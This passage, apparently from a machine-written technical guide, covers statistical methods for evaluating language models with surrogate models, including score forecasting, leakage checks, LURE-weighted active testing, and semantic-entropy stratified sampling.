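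A judge's correlation with human graders can also mean two different things, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) distinguish for automatic graders of text summaries in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. For the system-level correlation, the evaluator averages each system's grades over all items, then correlates the judge's averages with the humans'. For the item-level correlation, the evaluator correlates the judge's and humans' grades of the systems' outputs on each item, then averages the correlations over the items. The system-level correlation can be much higher because random grading errors largely cancel when grades are averaged over many items. It is the right measure for ranking systems, while the item-level correlation matters when the judge has to pick the better of two answers to the same question.

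Pairwise accuracy over several benchmarks also depends on how they are weighted. A benchmark with 40 systems contributes 780 pairs and one with five contributes only ten, so a few large benchmarks can determine the result. In Shan and colleagues' main comparison, three language models ordered 77 to 80% of pairs correctly when all pairs were weighted equally, but 71 to 75% when all benchmarks were weighted equally.

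### Worth in graded answers

An error of 15 points does not tell an evaluator whether the forecast saves any work. Shan and colleagues therefore convert the error into the number of the system's own graded answers that would give an equally good estimate. With k correct answers out of n, their simple estimate of the accuracy is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at one half and moves towards the observed share. A forecast m of the true accuracy a is then worth:

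n* = the smallest n for which E[((k + 1)/(n + 2) − a)²] ≤ E[(m − a)²]

E is the average over the systems and tests in the study, and over the random choice of which answers the evaluator grades. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% and the forecast is off by 15 percentage points, which gives a squared error of 0.0225. The simple estimate has an expected squared error of 0.0237 with five graded answers and 0.0206 with six. The forecast is therefore worth six answers, the smallest number at which the simple estimate has the lower error.

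This measure is useful for budgeting because the evaluator can work out what n* grades would cost. It also depends on which systems are in the study. If a system is right exactly half the time, the simple estimate is correct before any grading, so a forecast is worth no grades. A forecast with the same error is usually worth more grades on tests where most systems score very high or very low. Estimates of n* can also be imprecise. On one set of 277 cases, Shan and colleagues estimated it at four answers, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10.

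### The share of differences explained

Someone building a benchmark may want to know how much it will reveal about the differences between systems that a language model could not have guessed. For this, Shan and colleagues compute:

K = 1 − Var(e) / (r · Var(a))

Here a is each system's measured accuracy on the benchmark, and e is the forecasting error minus the average error. The factor r is the split-half reliability, not the Pearson correlation above. The evaluator finds it by dividing the questions into two halves and checking how closely the systems' results on one half match those on the other. Measured accuracies differ partly by luck because each system answers a limited number of questions. Multiplying by r removes the part due to luck from the differences to be explained.

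Suppose the measured accuracies have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points), r is 0.9 and the forecasting errors have a variance of 36. The true differences then have a variance of 90, and K is 1 − 36/90, or 60%. This is too low because luck in the measured accuracies also inflates the forecasting errors. If luck accounts for 10 of the 36, the forecasts explain 1 − 26/90, or about 71%, of the true variance.

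Because K subtracts the average error, it ignores whether a surrogate's predictions are too high or too low overall. If the true scores in the table had no noise, surrogate A would get 100% and surrogate B about 4%. K is stricter than a correlation about the size of the gaps between systems. A surrogate that ordered the systems perfectly but doubled every gap would have a correlation of 1 and a K of zero. A high K means that running the benchmark would mostly confirm known differences between systems, although its builders would still have to run it to learn the actual scores.

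### A fair test

These figures mean little if the surrogate has already seen the answers. The items used for scoring must be different from the examples in the prompt and from any items the evaluator used to choose the wording. Otherwise the surrogate may do well by copying, or because the evaluator tried many prompts and kept one that happened to score well on those items. For forecasts of scores, the evaluator has to hold out whole benchmarks. AIMS assigns benchmarks at random to a public training pool or a private test pool, and keeps all recorded answers to one question on the same side of any split. Shan and colleagues report separate results for the benchmarks that supplied no example to their prompt.

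A naive baseline shows how much of a surrogate's accuracy could be achieved without a language model. The usual baseline for errors in points is the average score. Predicting 66 for all four systems in the table gives a mean absolute error of 4, the same as surrogate B, so B's small error is not evidence of knowledge about the systems. Park and colleagues use the average of the scores being predicted, which is a demanding baseline because a real forecaster would not know it. Release date is a better baseline than random guessing for the order of systems. Ranking newer systems above older ones put 64% of the pairs in Shan and colleagues' main comparison in the right order, so a surrogate that got 65% right would have added almost nothing.

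Removing names from the prompt tests whether the surrogate is reasoning from the remaining information or remembering reputations and published results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names and 4.7 without them, compared with 4.6 for their statistical method. Using names is reasonable if the evaluator will always know them, but the accuracy they add won't carry over to an unknown system.

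Names are also hard to remove completely. Park and colleagues stripped them from descriptions of benchmarks, checked 60 descriptions by hand and found one where this had failed. When they let GPT-5 search the web, about 70% of the papers containing the answers became identifiable. They switched to a search tool that excluded those papers, and AIMS bans web search altogether. Limiting a search by date is unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to dates before 6 January 2021 that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of what happened that day. The same paper warns that the choice of questions can leak outcomes, since people write questions about companies that stayed in the news and not about those that closed. Benchmarks may have a similar problem, because those still in use tend to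 be the ones that separated systems well.

Testing a surrogate on systems and benchmarks released after its training cutoff rules out direct recall of their results. If only the benchmark is new, the surrogate can still use information about the systems from its training data. To measure accuracy on completely unfamiliar cases, both the systems and the benchmark should be new.

A drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff does not prove that earlier answers leaked into its training data. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models questions about world events that were all settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, although they could not have memorised any outcome. A model's training data is more informative about the period just after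 the cutoff than about later periods. Similarly, the drop that Shan and colleagues found for systems released after the cutoff need not come from leaked answers. A simple regression on the systems' names, providers and release dates got worse by about as much, although it could not have memorised published results.

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to separate leakage from this effect. If the cutoff is known precisely, the evaluator can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. The evaluator can also compare the surrogate with a control model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the surrogate's Brier score rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control model's rises from 0.18 to 0.21 over the same questions. The control model's increase of 0.03 reflects the age of its knowledge, so leakage accounts for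 the remaining 0.02 of the surrogate's 0.05 increase. Adding that 0.02 to the surrogate's score on the earlier questions gives an adjusted score of 0.17. This assumes that both models' knowledge fades at the same rate, and a much weaker control model would make the leakage look too large.

Even slight leakage can make a surrogate look much more accurate than it is. Suppose that, without leakage, a surrogate would give a probability of 0.6 to an outcome that turns out to be true, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a vague memory of the result moves the prediction halfway to certainty, to 0.8, the score falls to 0.04, a drop three quarters as large as knowing the answer would give. The cleanest test is to record forecasts before the results are public. Park and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 79 results from newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed.

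The uncertainty in the result depends on the number of systems as well as the number of questions. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval of a correlation r across n systems is tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)). A correlation of 0.8 has an interval from 0.59 to 0.91 across 25 systems, and from 0.34 to 0.95 across ten. Adding thousands of questions would not narrow these intervals much. Counting pairs of systems can make the sample look larger than it is, because the 45 pairs formed by ten systems are not independent.

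Bootstrapping, which recomputes a result on many random resamples of the data, can account for uncertainty from both the choice of systems and the choice of texts. Deutsch and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for a grader's system-level correlation from half of their systems and texts, then checked whether the intervals contained the correlation in the other half. When they resampled only the texts, the intervals contained it 58 to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. Resampling both systems and texts raised this to between 82 and 98%. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing language models. When resampling, the library keeps together repeated answers to one question, or several questions about one passage, because treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

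## Choosing which items to label when the answers are fixed options

Under uniform sampling, most labels go to items that the target system gets right. Active testing labels more of the items where the system probably fails, then corrects the score for the uneven sampling. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) introduced this correction for choosing training data, and Kossen and colleagues used it for active testing.

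### From expected loss to selection chances

For each item, the evaluator goes through the fixed list of answers and adds up the loss the target system would have if each one were right, weighted by the surrogate's probability for it:

a(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Here π(y|x) is the surrogate's probability for answer y, f(x) is the target's output and ℓ is the loss. With log loss, this is the expected loss from the previous section. If the evaluator only wants the share of right answers, the loss is 0 or 1, and the expected loss is one minus the surrogate's probability for the target's answer. For example, if the target answers B and the surrogate gives B a probability of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3.

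The evaluator then draws an item at random, with chances in proportion to the expected loss:

q(i) = a(xᵢ) / Σⱼ a(xⱼ)

The sum runs over the items not yet labeled. After an expert labels the chosen item, the evaluator removes it from the pool, rescales the remaining items' selection probabilities so that they add up to one, and draws again, repeating until the budget runs out.

The correction only works if every item has a known chance above zero of being chosen, which rules out the simpler method of always taking the item with the highest expected loss. If some items can never be chosen, the estimate is too low on average, because it leaves out their part of the total loss. Berrada and colleagues therefore set a minimum of a tenth of the chance under uniform sampling, and raised any lower chance to it.

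### Correcting for the uneven choice

A plain average of the chosen items' losses would make the target look worse than it is, because the sample contains too many hard items. LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, gives each loss a weight that depends on how likely the item was to come up:

R̂ = (1/M) · Σ vₘ · ℓₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1 )

N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels, ℓₘ is the loss on the m-th item drawn and qₘ is the chance that item had of being picked at that draw. Since N − m + 1 items are left at draw m, (N − m + 1) · qₘ is the ratio of the item's chance to the uniform chance. In a pool of 2,000 with 100 labels, the first item drawn gets a weight of 0.37 if it had three times the uniform chance and 9.6 if it had a tenth of it.

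Farquhar and colleagues derived these weights from a simpler estimate that the evaluator can make after each draw:

rₘ = ℓₘ / (N · qₘ) + (1/N) · Σ_{t<m} ℓₜ

The sum adds the losses of the items already labelled. The other term estimates the contribution of the remaining items from the one just drawn. Dividing by qₘ offsets how often each item comes up, so every rₘ equals the true risk on average. A plain average of these estimates would also be right on average, but it would give too much weight to early draws, whose losses appear again in every later estimate. In a pool of four items with all four labelled, the first item drawn would count 1.75 times and the last 0.25 times. LURE combines the estimates so that the expected weight is 1 at every position. If every remaining item is equally likely to be drawn at each step, or if the evaluator labels the whole pool, every weight is 1 and LURE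 becomes the ordinary average.

Nothing in this derivation requires the surrogate to be any good. A poor surrogate changes how widely the estimates scatter, but not their average.

### A four-item example

Suppose a pool has four items on which the target's losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. The true risk is their mean, 0.5. The evaluator can label only one item, so the LURE weight simplifies to 1/(4q). The table shows each item's chance q of being drawn and, after the arrow, the resulting estimate if it is drawn.

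| | Loss | Uniform chances | Well-placed chances | Misplaced chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 → 0.10 | 0.1 → 0.25 | 0.3 → 0.08 |
| Item 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 → 0.10 | 0.1 → 0.25 | 0.3 → 0.08 |
| Item 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.2 → 0.25 | 0.3 → 0.17 |
| Item 4 | 1.6 | 0.25 → 1.60 | 0.6 → 0.67 | 0.1 → 4.00 |
| Average estimate | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance | | 0.405 | 0.042 | 1.36 |

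The well-placed chances come from a surrogate that predicts losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. It badly underestimates the loss on item 4 but still ranks it highest, and the variance falls to about a tenth of its value under uniform sampling. The misplaced chances come from a surrogate that predicts item 4 will be the easiest. Nine times out of ten, the evaluator draws one of the other items and gets an estimate below 0.2, and one time in ten the estimate is 4. The estimate still averages 0.5, so the surrogate's errors add no bias, but the variance is more than three times that of uniform sampling.

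If the chances were exactly proportional to the true losses (0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8), each of the four draws would give an estimate of exactly 0.5. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this on image data by sampling in proportion to the true losses, which requires knowing all the labels beforehand. They also confirmed that the estimates were clearly too high without the weights. In the four-item pool, the unweighted loss under the well-placed chances averages 1.02, about twice the true risk.

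Weighting can make an estimate less accurate when some items have a very small chance of being picked. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) describes a variant that first picks a cluster of similar items and then an item within it. An item's chance of being picked was the product of the two probabilities, which was sometimes tiny, so some weights were huge. The weighted estimate varied so much that a plain average had a much lower error, despite its bias.

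### A better rule for accuracy

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that when the surrogate is unsure, the evaluator should sample items in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss, rather than the expected loss. For a loss of 0 or 1, this is the square root of the probability that the target is wrong.

The difference matters, for example, when a system makes 400 mistakes on 2,000 items and only 100 items can be labeled. Suppose the surrogate correctly identifies 600 items on which the system is wrong half the time. Those items contain 300 of the mistakes, and the other 1,400 contain the remaining 100. Sampling by expected loss assigns about 75 labels to the 600 doubtful items and 25 to the rest. About two of those 25 labels will reveal mistakes, and one more or one fewer changes the estimated accuracy by 2.8 points.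 The typical error is four percentage points, the same as under uniform sampling.

With a loss of 0 or 1 and a single label, a surrogate whose probabilities are exactly right and never zero does not reduce variance under the expected-loss rule. The square-root rule assigns about 53 labels to the doubtful items and 47 to the rest, which lowers the typical error to about 3.5 points. Uniform sampling would need about 134 labels to match that.

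Kossen and colleagues nevertheless reported that they needed fewer labels to estimate accuracy on an image test when they used the expected-loss rule. The minimum chance may partly explain this result, because it raises the smallest chances much as a square root does. They also measured the median squared error over many runs, which is insensitive to a few runs with very large errors.

### Cutting the cost for language models

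Berrada and colleagues reduced the computation needed for active testing by giving the surrogate a fixed prompt instead of retraining it, using a surrogate smaller than the target model, and selecting items to label by the surrogate's own uncertainty.

Besides saving computation, fixing the prompt means that an item's chance of selection no longer depends on the labels that come back, so the evaluator can draw all 100 items beforehand and send them to the experts in one batch. A method that updates after every label has to wait for each one, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, lists the extra waiting time among the drawbacks of adaptive selection. However, a fixed surrogate keeps making the same mistakes even when the new labels reveal them.

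A small surrogate may be less accurate than the target overall but still disagree with it on items the target gets wrong. Kossen and colleagues saw this with image classifiers trained on only 250 pictures. When the target was a neural network sorting pictures of clothing, the best surrogate was a random forest, a model built from many decision trees that needs much less computation. Its mistakes differed from the network's, so it exposed errors that a similar network would have repeated. In that test, using the target as its own surrogate did worse than uniform sampling, because a model's own probabilities cannot show where it is confidently wrong. In a separate test, averaging five small networks worked better than using one larger network.

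Selection by the surrogate's own uncertainty puts the surrogate's predictions in place of the target's in the expected loss. With log loss, the result is the surrogate's entropy:

H(x) = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log π(y|x)

Entropy is high when the surrogate spreads its probability over several answers and low when it puts most of it on one. In the running example, each item costs $3.26, so running the target on only the 100 chosen items saves about $6,200.

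However, the surrogate's entropy cannot detect a confident disagreement between the two models. If the surrogate gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and the target gives it 0.1, the expected loss is 2.19, which makes the item a strong candidate for labeling, but the surrogate's entropy is only 0.20. Berrada and colleagues still got good results with entropy, but they tested it on only one pair of models, with Llama 2 7B as the surrogate and Llama 2 70B as the target.

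Selecting items by entropy also makes their labels easier to reuse. LURE is unbiased for any target as long as the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection, so the same labelled items can be used to test another system. Selection based only on the surrogate isn't tailored to any one system, whereas items chosen to expose one system's mistakes may be a poor choice for testing the next.

### How much the method saved

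Berrada and colleagues used four pools: 10,000 sentences from film reviews, 6,000 subjective or objective sentences, 2,200 sentences of financial news, and 6,000 sentences from a white-supremacist forum for the hate-speech test. The targets were the two Llama 2 models, each with and without solved examples in the prompt. The same two models, always with examples, served as surrogates. The median reduction of 32% covers all these combinations and every label budget from 1 to 400.

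The 32% is a reduction in squared error, so the typical distance between the estimate and the true risk fell by about 18%. Uniform sampling would have needed roughly 47% more labels to match this. On financial news, for example, the larger target with examples had a true log loss of 0.215. With 100 labels, the median distance from that value was 0.023 under uniform sampling, 0.018 with the smaller surrogate and 0.016 with the larger one.

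Results vary widely between targets, which an overall median does not show. For the 70-billion-weight target, the following table gives active testing's squared error with 100 labels as a percentage of the error under uniform sampling. Figures below 100% mean active testing did better.

| Test | Target without examples, 7B surrogate | Target without examples, 70B surrogate | Target with examples, 7B surrogate | Target with examples, 70B surrogate |
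|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 70% | 37% | 62% | 49% |
| Film reviews | 49% | 38% | 87% | 178% |
| Subjective or objective | 72% | 21% | 125% | 76% |
| Hate speech | 74% | 50% | 114% | 95% |

Active testing helped in every case where the target had no examples. This was the easier task, because the target often misunderstood the labels while the surrogate had seen 50 correct ones. Once the target had the same examples, it was right on 90 to 96% of the sentences, and the smaller surrogate reduced the error on only two of the four tests. Someone evaluating a well-prompted, accurate system should therefore expect a smaller gain than 32%. (The 178% for film reviews came from wrong labels in the dataset.)

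For the target with examples, the method worked better on datasets where the 7-billion-weight surrogate predicted the target's losses more accurately. The correlation between expected and actual loss was 0.39 on financial news, 0.22 on film reviews, 0.15 on hate speech and −0.03 on subjective sentences. A correlation of 0.15 was apparently too low to help in this experiment.

How well a surrogate worked depended on more than its size. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights was a better surrogate for this target than the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on three of the four tests. With 100 labels, its errors were 51% of those from uniform sampling on financial news, 88% on hate speech and about 100% on the other two. Gemma is a newer model from another family, so both its better training and its different mistakes may have helped. Llama 2 also worked as a surrogate for Gemma, which suggests that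 an evaluator can use an older model to test a newer one of similar strength. Models with 1 and 2.7 billion weights generally did well when the target was given no examples, but were often no better than random choice when it was given some.

Earlier work with trained surrogates saved more labels. To evaluate image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on the simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of pictures. Their surrogates were groups of networks trained on 50,000 labelled images, far more information than fits in a prompt.

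Such savings depend on the surrogate as well as the dataset. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also used CIFAR-100, with a different type of classifier as the target and a small neural network as the surrogate. Uniform sampling beat LURE in that setting, probably because the surrogate tracked the target's losses poorly.

The answer format can matter too. In a sentiment test, "positive" means the same thing for every item, while option B in a multiple-choice test means something different for each question. *Generative Active Testing* applied active testing directly to multiple-choice questions and found that every selection rule it tried did significantly worse than random sampling. Berrada and colleagues had mixed results on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice.

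### Filling in the missing labels instead

The active surrogate estimator (ASE) of Kossen and colleagues averages the surrogate's expected losses over the whole pool:

R̂_ASE = (1/N) · Σ a(xᵢ)

The labels affect the result only by improving the surrogate, since the formula does not use them directly. The evaluator therefore picks the items from which the surrogate is likely to learn most about the target's losses, retrains the surrogate on their labels, and recomputes the average.

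In the four-item example, the surrogate that predicted losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 would give an ASE estimate of 0.25, half the true risk. Its squared error is 0.0625, well below the variance of 0.405 for a single uniformly chosen label. A biased estimate can therefore be better when there are very few labels. But if the surrogate stays fixed, its error stays the same however many labels the evaluator collects. With three labels, uniform sampling would have a variance of 0.045, lower than the surrogate's squared error.

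This is why ASE works poorly with a prompted surrogate. When Berrada and colleagues compared the two methods on targets with examples, ASE did well on hate speech with the larger target but was otherwise significantly worse than LURE. Their surrogate never changed, so the ASE estimate was constant. A crude surrogate makes LURE somewhat less precise, but with ASE the surrogate's errors directly affect the score.

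ASE had looked much better in the original image experiments. Kossen and colleagues tested classifiers on three datasets, with a group of networks trained on 40,000 images as the surrogate. Even with a fixed surrogate and no test labels, ASE was more accurate than LURE with up to 50 labels. The test images resembled the training images, so the surrogate already contained most of the information needed.

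In a harder test, they trained a model to read handwritten digits with every seven removed from its training data, then tested it on a pool that included sevens. ASE still beat LURE when the surrogate was retrained regularly, but both methods did poorly without retraining. At the start of this test, nearly all of ASE's error came from the surrogate's imperfect training, and only 0.00013% came from the limited size of the pool.

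ASE has an advantage over LURE when labels are unreliable. Under LURE, a wrong label can produce a large loss, and the weight increases that loss further if the surrogate expected a small one. ASE never puts an observed loss directly into the average, so one wrong label has less influence. This advantage requires a surrogate that accurately models the uncertainty in the labels.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their method uses surrogate predictions for the whole pool to remove the predictable part of each loss, then applies the LURE weights to the remainder. The estimate remains unbiased if the amount of adjustment is fixed. On the image tests where LURE did worse than uniform sampling, the combined method generally did better than both. They tested it on regression and image classification, so the size of the gain for language models is unknown.

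### Choosing a subset of a labelled test

When a test already has labels and the aim is to run the target on fewer items, the selection rule can use the right answer y. Berrada and colleagues chose items by:

a(x, y) = −log π(y|x)

The evaluator favours items on which the surrogate's own log loss is high, assuming they will be hard for the target too, and applies the LURE weights as before. This did better than uniform sampling on three of the four datasets, but not on financial news. Because the labels are already known, the evaluator can also check items with unusually high losses and remove those whose labels are wrong before testing begins.

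Because the rule does not involve the target, several systems can take the same subset. Adaptive tests choose each item according to the system's previous answers, so different systems get different items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* notes that this makes results harder to compare and reproduce.

A larger body of work uses the results of earlier systems to choose which items to label, without using a language model's predictions. Many of these methods use item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker from a table of past answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to a collection of safety tests. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the error of the overall score was 22% lower than with 25 random ones, and random selection needed about 55 items to reach the same error. Beyond 100 items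 there was no clear difference. A fixed subset was better than random selection only for tests of 10 to 50 items.

On three individual safety benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items gave an error 18 to 34% lower than ten random items did. The reported cost was 97 to 99% lower than that of the full benchmarks, but ten random items would save just as much, so the benefit of adaptive selection is the lower error.

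Careful selection doesn't always help. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested whether small subsets could reproduce the ranking of 12 models on a full set of items, and neither of its two selection rules reliably beat random choice at any subset size. Random subsets already reached a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 under one of the scoring methods, so there was little room for improvement. Estimating a score precisely is harder than ranking models whose abilities differ widely, so the two results don't contradict each other.

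### Estimating the error from a single run

Researchers can repeat active testing hundreds of times on a labelled benchmark to see how much the estimates vary. An evaluator with a new pool runs it only once and has to estimate the error from that run. This is easy with uniform sampling because the spread of the observed losses gives a standard error. Active testing had no comparable method until Berrada and colleagues proposed one based on bootstrapping.

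The evaluator first multiplies each observed loss by its weight. With 100 labels, this gives 100 weighted losses, and their average is the LURE estimate. The evaluator then resamples this list 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and averages each resample. The variance of these 1,000 averages estimates the squared error of the LURE estimate, because the error of an unbiased estimate comes only from variance.

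To check the method, Berrada and colleagues ran active testing 100 times and compared the bootstrap figures with the actual spread of the estimates. They also put an approximate 95% interval around each bootstrap figure. In most experiments with at least 100 labels, the interval contained the true squared error about 94% of the time. The paper's introduction puts this at 88%, which may include smaller budgets, where the bootstrap was less accurate, but the paper does not explain the difference.

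This interval describes the size of the error, not the target's score. If the estimated squared error is 0.0004, the standard error of the risk is 0.02. Adding and subtracting about twice that amount gives a rough interval for the risk, but Berrada and colleagues did not test how often such an interval contains the true risk.

The bootstrap also has no theoretical guarantee. It treats the weighted losses as independent draws from one distribution, but the evaluator drew each item from a pool that earlier draws had changed. A more practical weakness is that it can only resample losses the evaluator has already seen. Suppose a pool of 2,000 items contains 20 confident mistakes with a log loss of 5 each, which together add 0.05 to the risk. Suppose also that the surrogate's predictions make them all look easy, so each gets the minimum chance of being drawn, a tenth of the uniform one. About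 90% of runs with 100 labels will then include none of them, compared with about 36% under uniform sampling. The estimates from the runs that miss them will tend to be too low, and the bootstrap will not reveal this. In the remaining runs, a single such item usually adds about 0.5 to the estimate. The median squared error over many runs would also hide the problem, because it reflects the majority of runs that found none of these items.

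Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derived an interval for the risk itself that takes the changing pool into account. For LURE it is:

R̂ ± 1.96 · σ̂ / √M

σ̂² = (1/M) · Σ cₘ² · (rₘ − R̂)²

Here rₘ is the estimate after draw m from the derivation of LURE, and cₘ = N(N − M)/((N − m)(N − m + 1)) is the factor that evens out the positions. The interval is wide when the successive estimates disagree. They proved that its coverage approaches 95% as the number of labels grows, provided that every item's chance of being drawn stays above a minimum and the variance converges. The proof does not establish how many labels are enough. In their experiments, with a 90% coverage target and up to 500 labels, plain LURE's intervals sometimes needed many more labels to reach the target than their combined method's intervals did. With only 100 labels, an evaluator should treat either the bootstrap or this interval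 as a rough guide, especially if a few items with large weights account for much of the estimate.

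## Choosing which items to label when the answers are free text

A system that answers in free text gives a probability for each token it writes, not for each possible answer, so the evaluator has no fixed list of answers over which to sum the expected loss. Liu and colleagues first tried the most direct extension of Berrada and colleagues' method. They had the surrogate write an answer to each item, used its average entropy over the tokens to set the item's chance of selection, and kept the LURE weights. With 100 labels, this did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks.

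### Why the direct extension fails

Token entropy mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 0.94, but over the two meanings it is 0.33. An evaluator who selects items by token entropy will therefore label questions just because their answers can be phrased in many ways.

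Language models also tend to be overconfident. Liu and colleagues found that token entropies clustered at low values, so they hardly separated hard items from easy ones. The surrogate's and the target's entropies were only moderately correlated, and on many items one model was confident while the other was not.

Replacing token entropy with a measure based on meaning did not help as long as the LURE weights stayed. If an item is easy for the surrogate but the target gets it wrong, that one label can shift the whole score because the item has a large weight. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the weighting too.

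### Measuring uncertainty about meaning

Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) · log p(c|x)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and p(c|x) is the probability that the model gives an answer from that group to item x. In the earlier bridge example, the three causes had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.80, whereas ten identical answers would give zero.

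Kuhn and colleagues grouped two answers together if each implied the other. They checked this with a small language model, whose results matched their own judgement 93 to 96% of the time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) showed that counting the sampled answers in each group works about as well as using the model's own probabilities. A wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. The grouping can still fail, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and made the model's correct answers look uncertain.

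Ten samples are also too few to reveal every meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that semantic entropy computed from so few samples is too low on average. For example, if a model gives a second answer a tenth of the time, ten samples will miss it in 35% of cases, and the model will look certain.

### Sampling within groups

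Liu and colleagues' replacement uses the surrogate to sort items into groups (strata) and draws a random sample from each. A smaller model writes ten answers to every item. The evaluator computes the answers' semantic entropy and their self-consistency, the share that match the most common answer. Items with zero entropy form one group, and the evaluator divides the rest by entropy into four groups of equal size.

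The number of labels m_h for group h depends on its size N_h and its average self-consistency p_h:

m_h ∝ N_h · (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + δ)

The evaluator scales these values to add up to the label budget and gives every group at least one label. Without the offset δ, this would approximate Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its losses. A group in which the target is always right needs few labels because any item gives the same result. A group in which it is right half the time needs many, because a right-or-wrong outcome with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is highest at one half (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*). The evaluator does not know the target's success rate in each group, so it uses the surrogate's self-consistency instead.

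After labelling the chosen items, the evaluator averages the losses in each group and combines the averages:

R̂ = Σ_h (N_h/N) · ℓ̄_h

Here ℓ̄_h is the average loss of the labelled items in group h, and N is the size of the pool. Like LURE, this estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is bad. Every item in a group has the same chance of selection, so over many draws the sample average equals, on average, the group's true average. Weighting these averages by the known group sizes gives the true risk of the pool. If the surrogate sorts the items badly, the groups resemble one another and the method gains little over uniform sampling. If it misjudges the spread, the estimate varies more.

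As with selection by the surrogate's own entropy, the target has to answer only the items that the evaluator labels.

### Dividing 70 labels

Suppose a pool of 1,000 items has three groups of 500, 300 and 200, with average self-consistency of 0.98, 0.8 and 0.5. The estimated standard deviations are then 0.14, 0.4 and 0.5. Liu and colleagues add an offset of 0.75, which raises them to 0.89, 1.15 and 1.25. Multiplying these by the group sizes gives 445, 345 and 250, so the groups get about 30, 23 and 17 of the 70 labels. Without the offset, they would get 17, 29 and 24.

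The table compares these divisions in two situations. In one, the surrogate is a good guide, and the target is wrong on 2%, 20% and 50% of the items in the three groups. In the other, the target is wrong on 20% of the items in the group that looked easy. The errors in the table are the typical distances between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Labels per group | Error if the surrogate is a good guide | Error if the easy group hides mistakes |
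|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | varies | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| In proportion to group size | 35, 21, 14 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Offset of 0.75 | 30, 23, 17 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| No offset | 17, 29, 24 | 3.3 | 5.6 |

The offset makes the estimate somewhat less precise when the surrogate is right, but protects it when the surrogate is wrong. Without the offset, a misleading surrogate makes the estimate worse than one from uniform sampling. An offset of 0.75 is large, since the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome cannot exceed 0.5. With this offset, no group can receive more than 1.67 times as many labels per item as another (apart from rounding), and no single label can dominate the score as it can under LURE.

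Liu and colleagues tried offsets from 0.5 to 5 on one benchmark but did not report results without an offset. Offsets between 0.5 and 1 worked about equally well. Larger ones made the division more closely proportional to group size and increased the error.

### How many labels this saved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three language benchmarks and MMBench, a benchmark of questions about images. The table shows how many labels uniform sampling and their method each needed to reach the same squared error.

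| Benchmark | Items | Surrogate and target | Uniform sampling | Groups | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (57 academic subjects) | 3,000 | Qwen 3.5, 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, mostly science) | 12,032 | Qwen 3.5, 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images) | 4,329 | Qwen 3 VL, 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

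The average saving was 22.9%. With a fixed budget of 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than under uniform sampling.

Whether this saves money depends on what a label costs. On MMBench, the surrogate wrote 43,290 answers to save 12 labels. At GDPval's $86 per grade, those labels would be worth $1,032, so the method would save money only if each surrogate answer cost less than 2.4 cents. That price is realistic for a small model that answers briefly, but less so for one that reasons at length. On GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 items, the limit would be about 35 cents.

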